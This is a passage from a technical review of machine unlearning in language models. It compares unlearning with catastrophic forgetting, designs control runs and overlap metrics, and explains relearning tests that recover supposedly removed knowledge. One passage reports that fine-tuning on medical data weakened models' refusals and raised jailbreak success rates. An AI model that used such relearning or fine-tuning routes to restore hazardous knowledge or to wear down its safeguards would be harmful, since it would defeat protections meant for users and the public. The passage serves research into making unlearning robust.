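Chew and colleagues add a theoretical argument. If fine-tuning planted the knowledge, there is always a way to remove it at no cost, which is to return to the weights the model had before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge there is no such earlier model, and under their assumptions the score on other knowledge must fall by at least

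μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K.

Here γ is how far the score on the target has to fall, and K limits how fast that score can change as the weights move. The constant μ sets how steeply other knowledge suffers as the weights move away from the original, and ε₀ limits how fast that knowledge could improve at first. The bound is positive when γ is large enough. But it assumes that moving the weights increasingly harms other knowledge, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The first half of the argument shows only that a solution exists without harming other knowledge, not that NPO or any other method finds it.

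### Frequent facts are harder to remove

Pretrained facts also differ in how often a model reads them, from once or twice to thousands of times. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) controlled this frequency by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing one group of biographies ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn answers to questions about these people.

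When asked who someone's employer was, the smallest model's accuracy fell below 20%, both for people who appeared often in the training data and for those who appeared rarely. When Krishnan and colleagues had it complete a sentence from the biography instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more of its accuracy on the frequent people than on the infrequent ones. The pattern held across model sizes, and larger models kept more of the biographies while losing the answers to the questions. Krishnan and colleagues also tested a real model, OLMo-7B, on capitals, book authors and other facts, comparing groups whose frequency in the training data differed at least a hundredfold. Again, the frequent facts were harder to unlearn or only appeared to be gone.

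The benchmark DUAL varies both the frequency of facts and the training stage. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, started from about 57,000 facts in Wikidata, an open database, and kept the 28,600 that had a single answer and that Llama-3.1-8B already knew. They rated a fact's popularity by counting the Wikipedia language editions with a page on each of the two things it connects and adding the two counts. One copy of the model was the released version, and the other had an extra round of fine-tuning on all the DUAL questions using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then made each copy unlearn either the rarest or the most popular 5% of the questions about cities. The table gives ROUGE scores on the questions the model was meant to forget.

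| Model and forget set | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare facts | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned, rare facts | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained, popular facts | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned, popular facts | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Unlearning popular facts raised the pretrained copy's scores on those facts, and the rise remains unexplained. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the run acted as extra fine-tuning on familiar material. A change in how the model phrases its answers could also raise a ROUGE score, but that should have raised scores on the retained questions too, and those hardly moved.

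On the fine-tuned copy, the same methods reduced scores on the popular facts to between 0.21 and 0.36. Yet this copy had the same pretraining, so it had once known these facts just as well. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning gave the model a new, fragile way of answering, and unlearning disrupted this but left at least some of the older knowledge in place, though the scores alone cannot confirm that.

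Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the forget set before unlearning it, because forgetting is then smoother and 10–50% more of the other knowledge is preserved. The advice suits rare facts better than popular ones. When the fine-tuned copy unlearned popular facts by gradient ascent, its score on retained questions fell from 0.99 to 0.73. Smoother forgetting is also not an advantage if the extra fine-tuning mainly adds a fragile layer of knowledge that unlearning then removes.

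It is less clear whether frequency protects a fact during ordinary training. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for gene functions, that a model knew before fine-tuning. How often a term appeared in a body of text did not significantly predict whether the model would lose it, but with only 43 items, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Terms rehearsed in the fine-tuning set were 90% less likely to degrade than terms left out of it.

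This matters for benchmarks that plant facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, including TOFU and six of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed. The planted facts are likely to be fragile. A near-perfect score before unlearning does not rule this out, because Feng and colleagues found that knowledge can differ greatly in durability even when scores are equal. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark and still fail to remove a phone number or a chemical procedure that appeared repeatedly in the pretraining data.

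### Savings, an old test for hidden memory

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and then relearned them. Relearning was quicker, and he called the difference savings. If a list takes 100 repetitions the first time and 20 the second, the savings are 80%. A learner with no memory of the list should need about 100 repetitions again, so savings indicate that some trace survived even though the learner could recall nothing.

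Neural networks show savings too, and Palit and colleagues trace the evidence back to the 1980s. In 1989 Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg reported savings in networks that seemed to have forgotten their earlier training. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut had found that rehearsing a few old associations could also bring back unrehearsed ones. This is stronger evidence than quick relearning that the old learning survived, because practice on one item cannot directly teach the answer to another.

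### The spurious forgetting experiment

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, applied the same idea to language models. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained a model in three stages:

1. The model read statements about 100,000 people, over 80,000 training steps.
2. It learned to answer questions about the same people. Zheng and colleagues call this Task 0. It taught a way of answering but no new facts.
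3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people, with no further practice on the old ones. This was Task 1.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. It seemed implausible that so few steps had destroyed facts that took so long to learn, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model still had them. They took saved copies of the model from throughout training, fine-tuned each on half of the Task 0 questions for one epoch, and tested it on the other half. Training on the first half could not teach the model the answers to the second, so high accuracy on the second half would mean it had kept the facts.

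Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% even for a copy from the end of Task 1. The model had kept almost all the facts even though it answered most of the questions wrongly.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question. The changes in its weights support this. The first 150 steps of training on Task 1 moved the weights in nearly the same directions as Task 0 had, as if undoing the earlier training, while later steps moved them in different directions. Freezing the input embeddings and lowest layers raised final Task 0 accuracy from 11% to as much as 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%.

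The design limits how far the 96% applies elsewhere. The model learned the facts during a long pretraining stage and only the question format during fine-tuning. In TOFU, it learns both during fine-tuning, so ordinary further training might destroy more of a TOFU fact. The recovery stage also had plenty of training data, since half of Task 0 covers a great many questions.

A second experiment is less convincing as evidence of a hidden trace. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it obey any request lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusing harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%. But refusal is a single general habit, so ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch.

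### How an answer can disappear and return

Palit and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this forgetting in October 2026. They randomly split the possible answers to each question into two halves, then trained a model on facts about two groups of people. Group A's answers came from the first half and group B's from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

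To explain the collapse, they write the key of each fact as

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e,

where μ is a component that all keys share, e is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A step on a new fact moves an old fact's hidden state in proportion to k_new · k_old. The specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so this product is about α for every pair, and the old hidden states all move at the same rate:

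dh_old/dt ≈ −α · δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. When the new answers have something in common, so do the errors, and every old fact shifts towards the new answers.

Suppose the new people were all born in Asian cities. After a few training steps, the model might give Ruta Holm's birthplace as Osaka. But the training makes all Asian cities more likely relative to all European ones without reordering the European ones, so Tartu can still rank first among them. The model still stores the fact but has lost access to it.

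The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which the network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so the part that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks as the common shift grows. Once the model starts learning the new facts individually, it needs that part to answer correctly, so further training reduces the shift and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow final decline, which is real loss.

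Interventions support this account. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's output scores, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B and tracked real-world facts it could already recall. Recall collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall did not recover on its own. Even in that case, removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This evidence comes from one pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues expect the spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data.

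### When the loss becomes real

The ability to relearn forgotten material quickly does not last indefinitely. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then continued with English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations still distinguished sensible French sentences from shuffled ones until about step 100, when they began to lose the distinction. If French returned to the training data before that loss began, the model recovered it immediately. If French returned later, the model relearned it much less well. English and Turkish gave similar results.

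Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to the difference between steady and random changes in the weights. With the common optimiser Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. After t steps, movement in a consistent direction adds up to about ηt, while random steps mostly cancel and add up to about η√t. In their account, steady movement stops the model from producing the old material, and random movement slowly degrades the representations. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time until the behaviour disappears but quadruple the time until the representations do. Experiments on an artificial grammar at three learning rates matched this prediction. Training at a low learning rate is thus more likely to leave hidden knowledge behind, which may partly explain the high recovery in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who fine-tuned at a very low rate.

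A model can also truly lose knowledge when it runs out of storage capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, which brought it close to the most it could store. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A similar model with less pretraining had room for both, and a KL penalty on text it had generated let it learn Spanish with almost no loss of English. Marek and colleagues did not try to recover the lost English, but a full model has no room to store it elsewhere. Most unlearning runs use little data and much larger models, so storage is less likely to limit them.

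Catastrophic forgetting is therefore often reversible, and a model may still store a fact it has forgotten. So if the targeted facts return in a relearning test on an unlearned model, the unlearning method may have suppressed them, but it may equally have caused ordinary forgetting.

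## How much of what unlearning removes would have been forgotten anyway?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment that would directly show how much of what unlearning removes would have been forgotten anyway. To run it, researchers would make one copy of a model unlearn the forget set by gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL term, or NPO, and give a second copy the same amount of ordinary training. They would then compare, fact by fact, what the two copies had lost.

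Parts of the experiment have been done. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* covers all four kinds of method, but it uses average scores, and its criterion for catastrophic forgetting doesn't involve ordinary training. In other work, researchers have compared the items lost in different unlearning runs, or used ordinary training as a baseline without listing the items it removed.

### Three possible control runs

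A control run shows what the model would have lost if nobody had tried to make it forget the target. Researchers can build one in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Control run | What it shares with the unlearning run | What any extra loss under unlearning reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the retain set | Practice on retained facts | The forgetting term |
| Ordinary training on unrelated text | The amount of training | The unlearning data and loss together |
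| The same unlearning method, aimed at a random set | The loss function and its side effects | The choice of target |

The natural control for gradient difference is training on the retain set alone, which is the same run without the ascent term. Gradient ascent with a KL term has no exact equivalent, because a model trained only to stay close to the original would never change. Its control has to use ordinary gradient descent on the same retained data instead. In both controls, the model trains on retained facts, such as Ruta Holm's birthplace, but not on forget facts, such as Ansgar Pell's birthplace, so it may lose more forget facts than retained ones for that reason alone.

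Training on unrelated text doesn't refresh the model's knowledge of either novelist. But it is hard to choose this text, because training on a new collection of facts causes far more forgetting than training on code or chat.

The random-set control applies gradient ascent or NPO to facts drawn at random from the same population as the forget set, such as twenty questions about another invented novelist, and then tests the model on Pell. If the model loses Pell's birthplace about as often when the run targets somebody else as when it targets Pell, the method is damaging the model's knowledge of such facts in general. Ordinary training can't show this because it has no ascent step. The researcher should draw several random sets that exclude Pell's facts, and leave each set's own facts out of the comparison.

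These controls differ from the retrained reference. Dolgova and Stich define collateral forgetting as needless damage to predictions that retraining would have preserved, which is a good standard for the retained facts. But a retrained model never learned about Pell, so we can't use it to tell whether a model that did would have forgotten those facts through ordinary training.

### Matching the runs

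Yu and colleagues found that the order of earlier training changes the effect of unlearning, so both runs have to start from the same checkpoint.

The control should also match the unlearning run in number of steps, batch size, optimiser and learning rate, though some unlearning runs use more than one learning rate. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller learning rate for ascent on the forget set than for descent on the retain set, to keep the run stable. Gradient difference also uses two sets of examples per update, so a control with the same number of steps may train on half as much text.

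Even when runs are matched this carefully, the overall damage can differ. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared two versions of each unlearning run on Qwen3.5-27B, both with 236 forget examples and five epochs. One forget set concentrated on the target facts, and the other included supporting facts from which the model could infer them. The score for preserving other knowledge was lower with the second set under all five methods. For gradient ascent, it was 0.857 with the first set and 0.745 with the second.

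Runs matched on the amount forgotten can still differ widely in how much other knowledge they lose. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), two NPO runs on a Llama model used the same learning rate, and both lowered the forget score from 100 to 20. The run with a small weight on the retain term lowered the retain score from 51.1 to 17.8, while the run with ten times that weight lowered it only to 40.9.

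A better approach is to save checkpoints throughout both runs, measure each checkpoint's prediction loss on text that neither run trained on, and compare checkpoints where that loss has risen by the same amount. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) does something similar for unlearning runs. It varies the number of ascent steps, plots how much the model has forgotten against how much it has kept, and compares both the whole curves and the retention at a fixed level of forgetting.

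Comparing an unlearning run with a control run of the same number of steps shows how much of the target knowledge the same amount of training would have removed anyway. Comparing it with a control that did equal damage outside the target shows whether unlearning removed more of the target knowledge, which is closer to what selective removal means. This second comparison is sometimes impossible because the control is so mild that it never does as much harm as the unlearning run.

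### Measuring the overlap

Take 100 forget facts, twenty each about Pell and four other invented novelists, and 100 retained facts about Holm and four more. The model knows all 200 at first. The unlearning run loses 80 forget facts and 45 retained ones. The control run loses 60 and 40. For the forget facts, the two runs compare like this:

| | Lost in the control | Kept in the control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
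| Lost in the unlearning run | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Kept in the unlearning run | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Write U for the set of forget facts lost in the unlearning run and C for the set lost in the control. The share of unlearned facts that the control also lost is

|U ∩ C| / |U| = 55/80 ≈ 69%.

The control lost 60% of all the forget facts, so any 80 facts picked at random would include about 48 that the control lost. The actual overlap was 55, only seven more than expected by chance. That difference is still unlikely to be an accident, because if the losses in the two runs were unrelated, an overlap of 55 or more would occur about once in 2,000 trials.

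The Jaccard index treats the two runs symmetrically. It divides the facts lost in both by the facts lost in either:

|U ∩ C| / |U ∪ C| = 55/85 ≈ 0.65.

It too needs a baseline, since unrelated losses of this size would give 48/92, or about 0.52.

Cohen's kappa builds the correction for chance into the measure. The runs agree on 70 facts, 55 lost in both and 15 kept in both, so the observed agreement is 0.70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Kappa is the excess over chance as a fraction of the most it could be:

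κ = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.32.

A kappa of 0 means the runs agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they lost exactly the same facts. Because these runs lost different numbers of facts, the highest possible kappa is about 0.55, which would occur if all 60 facts lost in the control were also lost under unlearning.

Two runs can have a positive kappa without working in the same way, because some facts are fragile and disappear under almost any training. Training also involves random choices, so even two copies of the same control run would not lose identical facts. Repeating each run with different random seeds helps, because the overlap between repeats gives a realistic ceiling for agreement between the two runs.

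None of these three measures uses the retained facts. The difference in differences does:

selective excess = (80 − 60) − (45 − 40) = 15 points.

The unlearning run lost 20 more of the target facts than the control did, but it also lost 5 more of the facts it was meant to keep, so it was somewhat more destructive in general. Subtracting those 5 leaves a loss of 15 specific to the target facts.

Without the control, a researcher would compare 80 with 45 and report the 35-point gap as evidence of selective forgetting. But the control, which has no unlearning objective, shows a 20-point gap between the same two groups, so more than half of the apparent selectivity would have been there anyway.

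With only 200 facts, a result of 15 points is also imprecise. If 30 of the retained facts are lost in both runs, and the facts are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the excess runs from about 1 to 29 points. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because a model tends to keep or lose twenty facts about one novelist together.

### Which retained facts to compare

The calculation assumes that a more destructive run would have harmed both groups of facts equally, which is plausible only if the groups are alike. It matters when the model learned the facts, because Chew and colleagues found that models lose fine-tuned knowledge faster than pretrained knowledge. The wording used in training matters too. Wu and colleagues taught models facts about invented people using either one phrasing or three. Removing the forget facts without collateral loss was harder when they had three phrasings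 and the retained facts had one, and easier when this was reversed. The same algorithm can therefore appear more or less selective depending on how the model learned the two sets.

The selective excess also depends on how similar the retained facts are to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in the model's internal representations, and found that answers to the closest examples deteriorated most after unlearning. If the comparison uses only distant facts, the retained loss will be small and the selective excess will look larger. *RUBY* (2025) similarly argues that the forget and retain sets in existing benchmarks are often so unlike each other that it is easy to overestimate how well a method separates them. It adds new queries that combine forget and retain information to varying degrees. For the calculation above,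 a researcher could report the excess separately for near and distant retained facts, because damage to near facts, such as those involving Holm, is a different failing from damage to distant ones, such as the capital of Peru.

### When nearly everything is gone

Suppose both runs lose 95 of the 100 forget facts. At least 90 of the lost facts must be the same, because each run keeps only five. The share is therefore at least about 95% and the Jaccard index at least 0.90, even if the runs are unrelated.

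Kappa does not have this flaw, but it becomes erratic. With five survivors in each run, kappa is −0.05 if the runs have none in common, 0.16 if they share one, and 0.37 if they share two. A single shared fact, which the model may have got right by luck, therefore raises kappa by about 0.2.

The difference in differences also fails when the control has lost nearly all the facts. If the control has lost 95 of 100, even a strongly targeted method can show an extra loss of at most five. A fully collapsed model is the extreme case, since it has lost every fact, whether targeted or not. The comparison is most informative when the model loses much of the forget set but still works.

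The one published measure of this kind comes from a paper on a different problem. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether unlearning still works when the forget data are incomplete or altered. The experiments used the model Zephyr-7B, the biology questions from WMDP, and RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards a random vector while holding its representations of other text in place. Some runs used the original documents, while others used documents with 30% of the tokens masked, or versions rewritten by a language model, with or without a hidden watermark.

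They then compared which questions the resulting models answered wrongly. Their measure, error set overlap, is the Jaccard index of two models' sets of errors. Every run on altered data had an overlap of more than 93% with the run on the original documents.

The overlap of 0.93 includes questions that Zephyr couldn't answer even before unlearning. It got about 36% of the questions wrong then, and about 68% after unlearning on the original documents. If the first 36% stayed wrong in both runs, the overlap would be about 0.62 even if the new errors fell at random. If those 36% stayed wrong, the 0.93 overlap for all errors also corresponds to about 0.86 for the newly lost questions, which is still very high.

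But the model had also lost about four fifths of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and it continued passages on biosecurity with strings of punctuation and line breaks. Two models that have broken down in the same subject may choose the same answer letter repeatedly and so make the same mistakes. The model's breakdown was local, since its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%.

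Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared unlearning runs only with one another, so their result does not show how much of the loss ordinary training would have caused. It does suggest an upper limit on the overlap to expect between an unlearning run and a control run. Losses under RMU are reproducible enough that a low overlap with a control run could not be put down to random variation between runs.

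### Unlearning a reasoning skill

The clearest recent figures on how much unlearning removes beyond its target come from mathematics. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning had improved through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded when a program confirms its answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 2,000 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, then applied RLVR to the same problems.

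The forget set contained 150 harder problems from the MATH dataset, on counting and probability, geometry, and number theory. The retained problems were 200 from other MATH categories and 256 from GSM8K. Each unlearning run took 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Model | Target MATH problems (150) | Other MATH problems (200) | GSM8K problems (256) |
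|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| Gradient ascent | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| NPO | 23 | 54 | 168 |
| SimNPO, which needs no copy of the original model | 20 | 54 | 172 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 44 | 74 | 187 |

Gradient ascent cut accuracy by 15.3 points on the target problems, 10.5 on the other MATH problems and 6.25 on GSM8K. NPO and SimNPO had similar effects. Adding a retain term prevented most of the damage to non-target problems, but it also prevented the model from forgetting the target problems.

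Percentage points are a little misleading because the model could solve only a minority of the MATH problems before unlearning. Gradient ascent reduced the number of target problems it solved by 51% and the number of other problems by 27%. The loss outside the target was therefore about half as large as the loss inside it in relative terms, and about two thirds as large in percentage points. The 95% intervals for the two drops overlap heavily. They run from 8.0 to 22.7 points for the target problems and from 3.5 to 17.5 for the others.

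Gradient ascent was not visibly selective for its target on a second model, Qwen3-1.7B. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on the target problems and by 14.0 points on the other MATH problems.

The study has no control run with ordinary training, so these figures measure damage in general and don't show how much would have been lost anyway. Algebra and number theory use many of the same skills, so an ascent step on one may damage the other where ordinary training would not. Gradient ascent also left the first model solving fewer target problems than the 34 the base model solved before any fine-tuning, so the run removed more than fine-tuning had added.

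Zhou and colleagues' sweep of learning rates shows that a matched control would be hard to add. With gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000003, the first model lost only three target problems. At 0.000007, it solved none of the target problems, 7 of the other MATH problems and 13 of the 256 GSM8K problems. Since roughly doubling the learning rate was enough to go from almost no effect to collapse, two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps could easily do very different amounts of harm.

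The paper's own method, MAST, gets closer to selective forgetting. It updates 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices and freezes everything else. It chooses the matrices by how much RLVR changed them, how far those changes lie outside the main directions of the original weights, and how closely the changes align with the gradient of the forgetting loss. On the first model, MAST with gradient ascent reduced the number of target problems solved from 45 to 37. The number solved went from 77 to 76 on the other MATH problems and from 188 to 190 on GSM8K.

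Here Zhou and colleagues compared individual problems before and after. The model lost eight target problems and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all eight changes would be in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078, which is the p-value of McNemar's test. The same test could compare an unlearning run with a control. In the worked example, it would compare the 25 forget facts lost only under unlearning with the 5 lost only in the control, giving a p-value of about 0.0003. This would show that unlearning removed more of the forget set, but not that the extra loss was selective, because the test leaves out the retained facts.

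MAST also changes the weights much less than a full update does, which alone might explain why it does less damage to other abilities. A stronger MAST run is evidence against that explanation. It removed 17 target problems and 6 other MATH problems, whereas the full update removed 23 and 21. On Qwen3, however, MAST's advantage on MATH largely disappears. The model lost 9 of the 41 target problems it could solve (22%) and 17 of the 74 others (23%).

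Zhou and colleagues' random control randomised which matrices to update, not which problems to forget. At a similar level of forgetting, models updated through 96 randomly chosen matrices solved 182 to 186 GSM8K problems, compared with 190 for MAST. The small difference is unsurprising because any two sets of 96 matrices chosen from 112 share at least 80.

Their diagnostics also show that whether an item counts as lost can depend on the test. After gradient ascent, the tokens of the worked solutions became less likely, but the tokens of the correct final answers became about 2.7 times as likely on average. A test that had the model solve the problem would record a loss, while a test based on the probability of the right answer would record an improvement. The unlearning run and its control therefore need the same criterion for the overlap between their lost items to be meaningful.

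### Training on retained data often removes little

If unlearning mostly worked through catastrophic forgetting, continued training on the retain set alone should remove much of the model's knowledge of the forget set, but several results suggest that it doesn't.

*Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (He, Sarwar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small language models to label names in a sentence, such as those of people, diseases and chemicals. It then removed 1% or 10% of the training sentences and continued training on the rest for many epochs. The table gives F1 scores on the removed sentences in the 10% case.

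| Dataset | Retrained reference | Further training on the rest | Reversed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT16 (social media) | 58.3 | 98.4 | 65.5 |
| WNUT17 (social media) | 74.2 | 97.7 | 69.8 |
| NCBI-Disease | 84.2 | 94.3 | 85.7 |
| ChEMU (chemistry) | 96.7 | 99.5 | 89.7 |

Models never trained on the WNUT16 sentences scored 58.3 on them. The model trained on those sentences and then on others scored 98.4, so it had forgotten almost nothing. Reversing the gradients on the removed sentences lowered the score to 65.5. On this evidence, ordinary training accounts for very little of what an unlearning method removes. The chemistry dataset is weaker evidence because even the retrained reference model scores nearly 97 on it, so there was hardly anything to forget.

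A simple calculation explains why. Suppose a linear model with weights w₀ fits all its training data, so that X_r w₀ = y_r for the retained examples X_r and their correct outputs y_r. The gradient of the squared error on those examples is proportional to

X_rᵀ(X_r w₀ − y_r) = 0.

If the model already fits the retained data perfectly, fine-tuning on that data doesn't change it, so it keeps what it learned from the forget set. *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear regression in more detail and also finds that fine-tuning can bring the loss on the retained data to zero while the influence of the forgotten data persists. A language model never fits its data perfectly, but training it on facts it already knows well barely changes its weights.

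The result is therefore specific to training on material the model already knows. It is weak evidence about training on new text, which produces large errors and large changes in the weights. Labelling names also differs from recalling facts. The retained sentences exercise the same labelling skill as the removed ones, so training on them may help preserve the performance being tested.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a model forget everything outside a chosen field, including how to answer harmful requests. One baseline trained Llama and OLMo chat models only on the retained data, which were medical instructions new to the models' fine-tuning. The models forgot a good deal, but not how to answer harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose in 15 of 16 comparisons across two sets of harmful questions and two sets of jailbreaks (harmful questions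 disguised to get past a model's safeguards). For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate on one jailbreak set rose from 18% to 60%.

The medical training seems to have weakened the models' tendency to refuse while leaving their ability to answer intact. An unlearning run on harmful examples instead reduced harmful answers to the plain harmful questions to zero on all four models. Ordinary forgetting could not have produced the unlearning result for this target, since it made harmful answers more common.

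Evidence of this kind rules out the strongest version of the claim that unlearning is just catastrophic forgetting, at least if "forgetting" means what happens during further training on retained data. But such training is the mildest control available. A developer who used only this control would attribute nearly all the lost knowledge to the unlearning objective, and would miss the possibility that gradient ascent on text about a different novelist would have removed Pell's birthplace just as well.

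## How does a relearning test work, and what does each outcome mean?

A control run shows how many facts the model would have lost through ordinary training, but not whether it could recover any of them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that researchers should judge forgetting partly by how readily a model relearns with a little guidance, since a model can perform badly now and still be close to recovering. In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model and check which lost answers return.

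### The procedure

1. Test the original model and keep only the items it answers correctly.
2. Run the unlearning method, test the model again, and list the items it has lost.
3. Train the unlearned model briefly on relearning data that contains none of the tested items.
4. Test it once more and note which lost items have returned.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the control run and on the retrained reference, with the same data, number of steps and learning rate.

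The test needs the control run because models can also recover facts they lost through ordinary training. It needs the reference because the relearning data might teach the model the answers or make them easier to guess.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, set out the comparison with the reference formally, for image classifiers. They split the forget set into a part F₁ for relearning and a held-out part F₂. They then fine-tune both the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the retain set plus F₁. Unlearning succeeds by their standard if, after this training,

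accuracy of the unlearned model on F₂ ≤ accuracy of the reference on F₂.

They let F₁ contain 0, 10 or 100 images. They also tested a model that had only been trained further on the retain set, with a penalty that shrinks its weights. This is close to a control run.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) explains why high recovery means little without a reference. The paper studies image classifiers that unlearn a whole class, such as cats. A network that was never trained on cats may have features that separate cats from dogs, so it can learn the class quickly. The paper therefore subtracts the reference's relearning score from the unlearned model's, and treats a positive difference as stronger evidence of leftover knowledge than high recovery alone.

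For facts from pretraining there is usually no retrained reference. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, compare the unlearned model with the original instead. They give both models the same relearning and calculate

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model,

using only facts held out of the relearning data. This rate differs from the share of lost facts that return. A method that removed nothing would have a recovery rate of 100%, although no fact had been lost and so none could return. Guessing also raises the rate. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% and has a recovery rate of 31%.

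### Four kinds of relearning data

| Relearning data | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other retained facts | Do the forget facts return when the model's related knowledge does? | The retained data may contain clues to the forget facts |
| Unrelated text | Does the loss survive ordinary further training? | The text may be too remote to restore anything, and may cause more forgetting |
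| Part of the forget set | Does practice on some forgotten facts bring back the others? | The two parts may share information |
| The whole forget set | How fast does the model relearn the facts? | The data contain the answers, so almost any working model ends up with a high score |

Other retained facts are the best training data for testing whether unlearning was really general forgetting, because training on them should repair general damage without exposing the model to the forget set. If the model lost Ansgar Pell's birthplace only because a whole area of its knowledge was damaged, it should recover that birthplace along with Ruta Holm's.

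When a model recovers lost facts after training on unrelated text, this is the most striking evidence that it had retained them, because such text is unlikely to have taught the answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports this kind of recovery. If the facts don't return, the result is hard to interpret.

Retraining the model on part of the forget set is more likely to reveal hidden knowledge. Unlearning affected the whole set in the same way, so training that reverses its effect on one part may also reverse it on the rest.

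Papers label these kinds of data inconsistently. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods and metrics, calls relearning "benign" if it uses any data other than the forget set. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses "benign" for a separate dataset and "adversarial" for the retain set, which gives a stronger signal for recovery.

Relearning data can also vary in how close they are to the target, which *BLUR* (2025) grades by topic. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the three grades are passages about Harry Potter, text about wizards and magic, and meaningless filler. The format matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that questions about other people in the same format as the test brought back more of the unlearned information than differently phrased questions about the targeted people. A test of Pell's birthplace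 should therefore include birthplace questions about other novelists in its relearning data. Otherwise, the fact may stay hidden only because the model has had no practice with that kind of question.

### Keeping the tested items out

If the relearning data include Pell's birthplace, a correct answer afterwards shows only that the model can learn it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* has this problem in its main experiments, which relearn on the forget set and then measure accuracy on it. After one series of NPO runs with a KL term, relearning brought accuracy to 83.8%, higher than the original model's 78.9%. The paper suggests that unlearning may have helped the model reorganise what it knew, but a simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on the test texts again.

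Leaving the exact questions out of the relearning data may not be enough. If the data describe Pell as a Portuguese writer, Porto becomes a much better guess. Deeb and Roger therefore use facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. For the same reason, a researcher who retrains a model on part of TOFU's forget set should split the set by author rather than by question.

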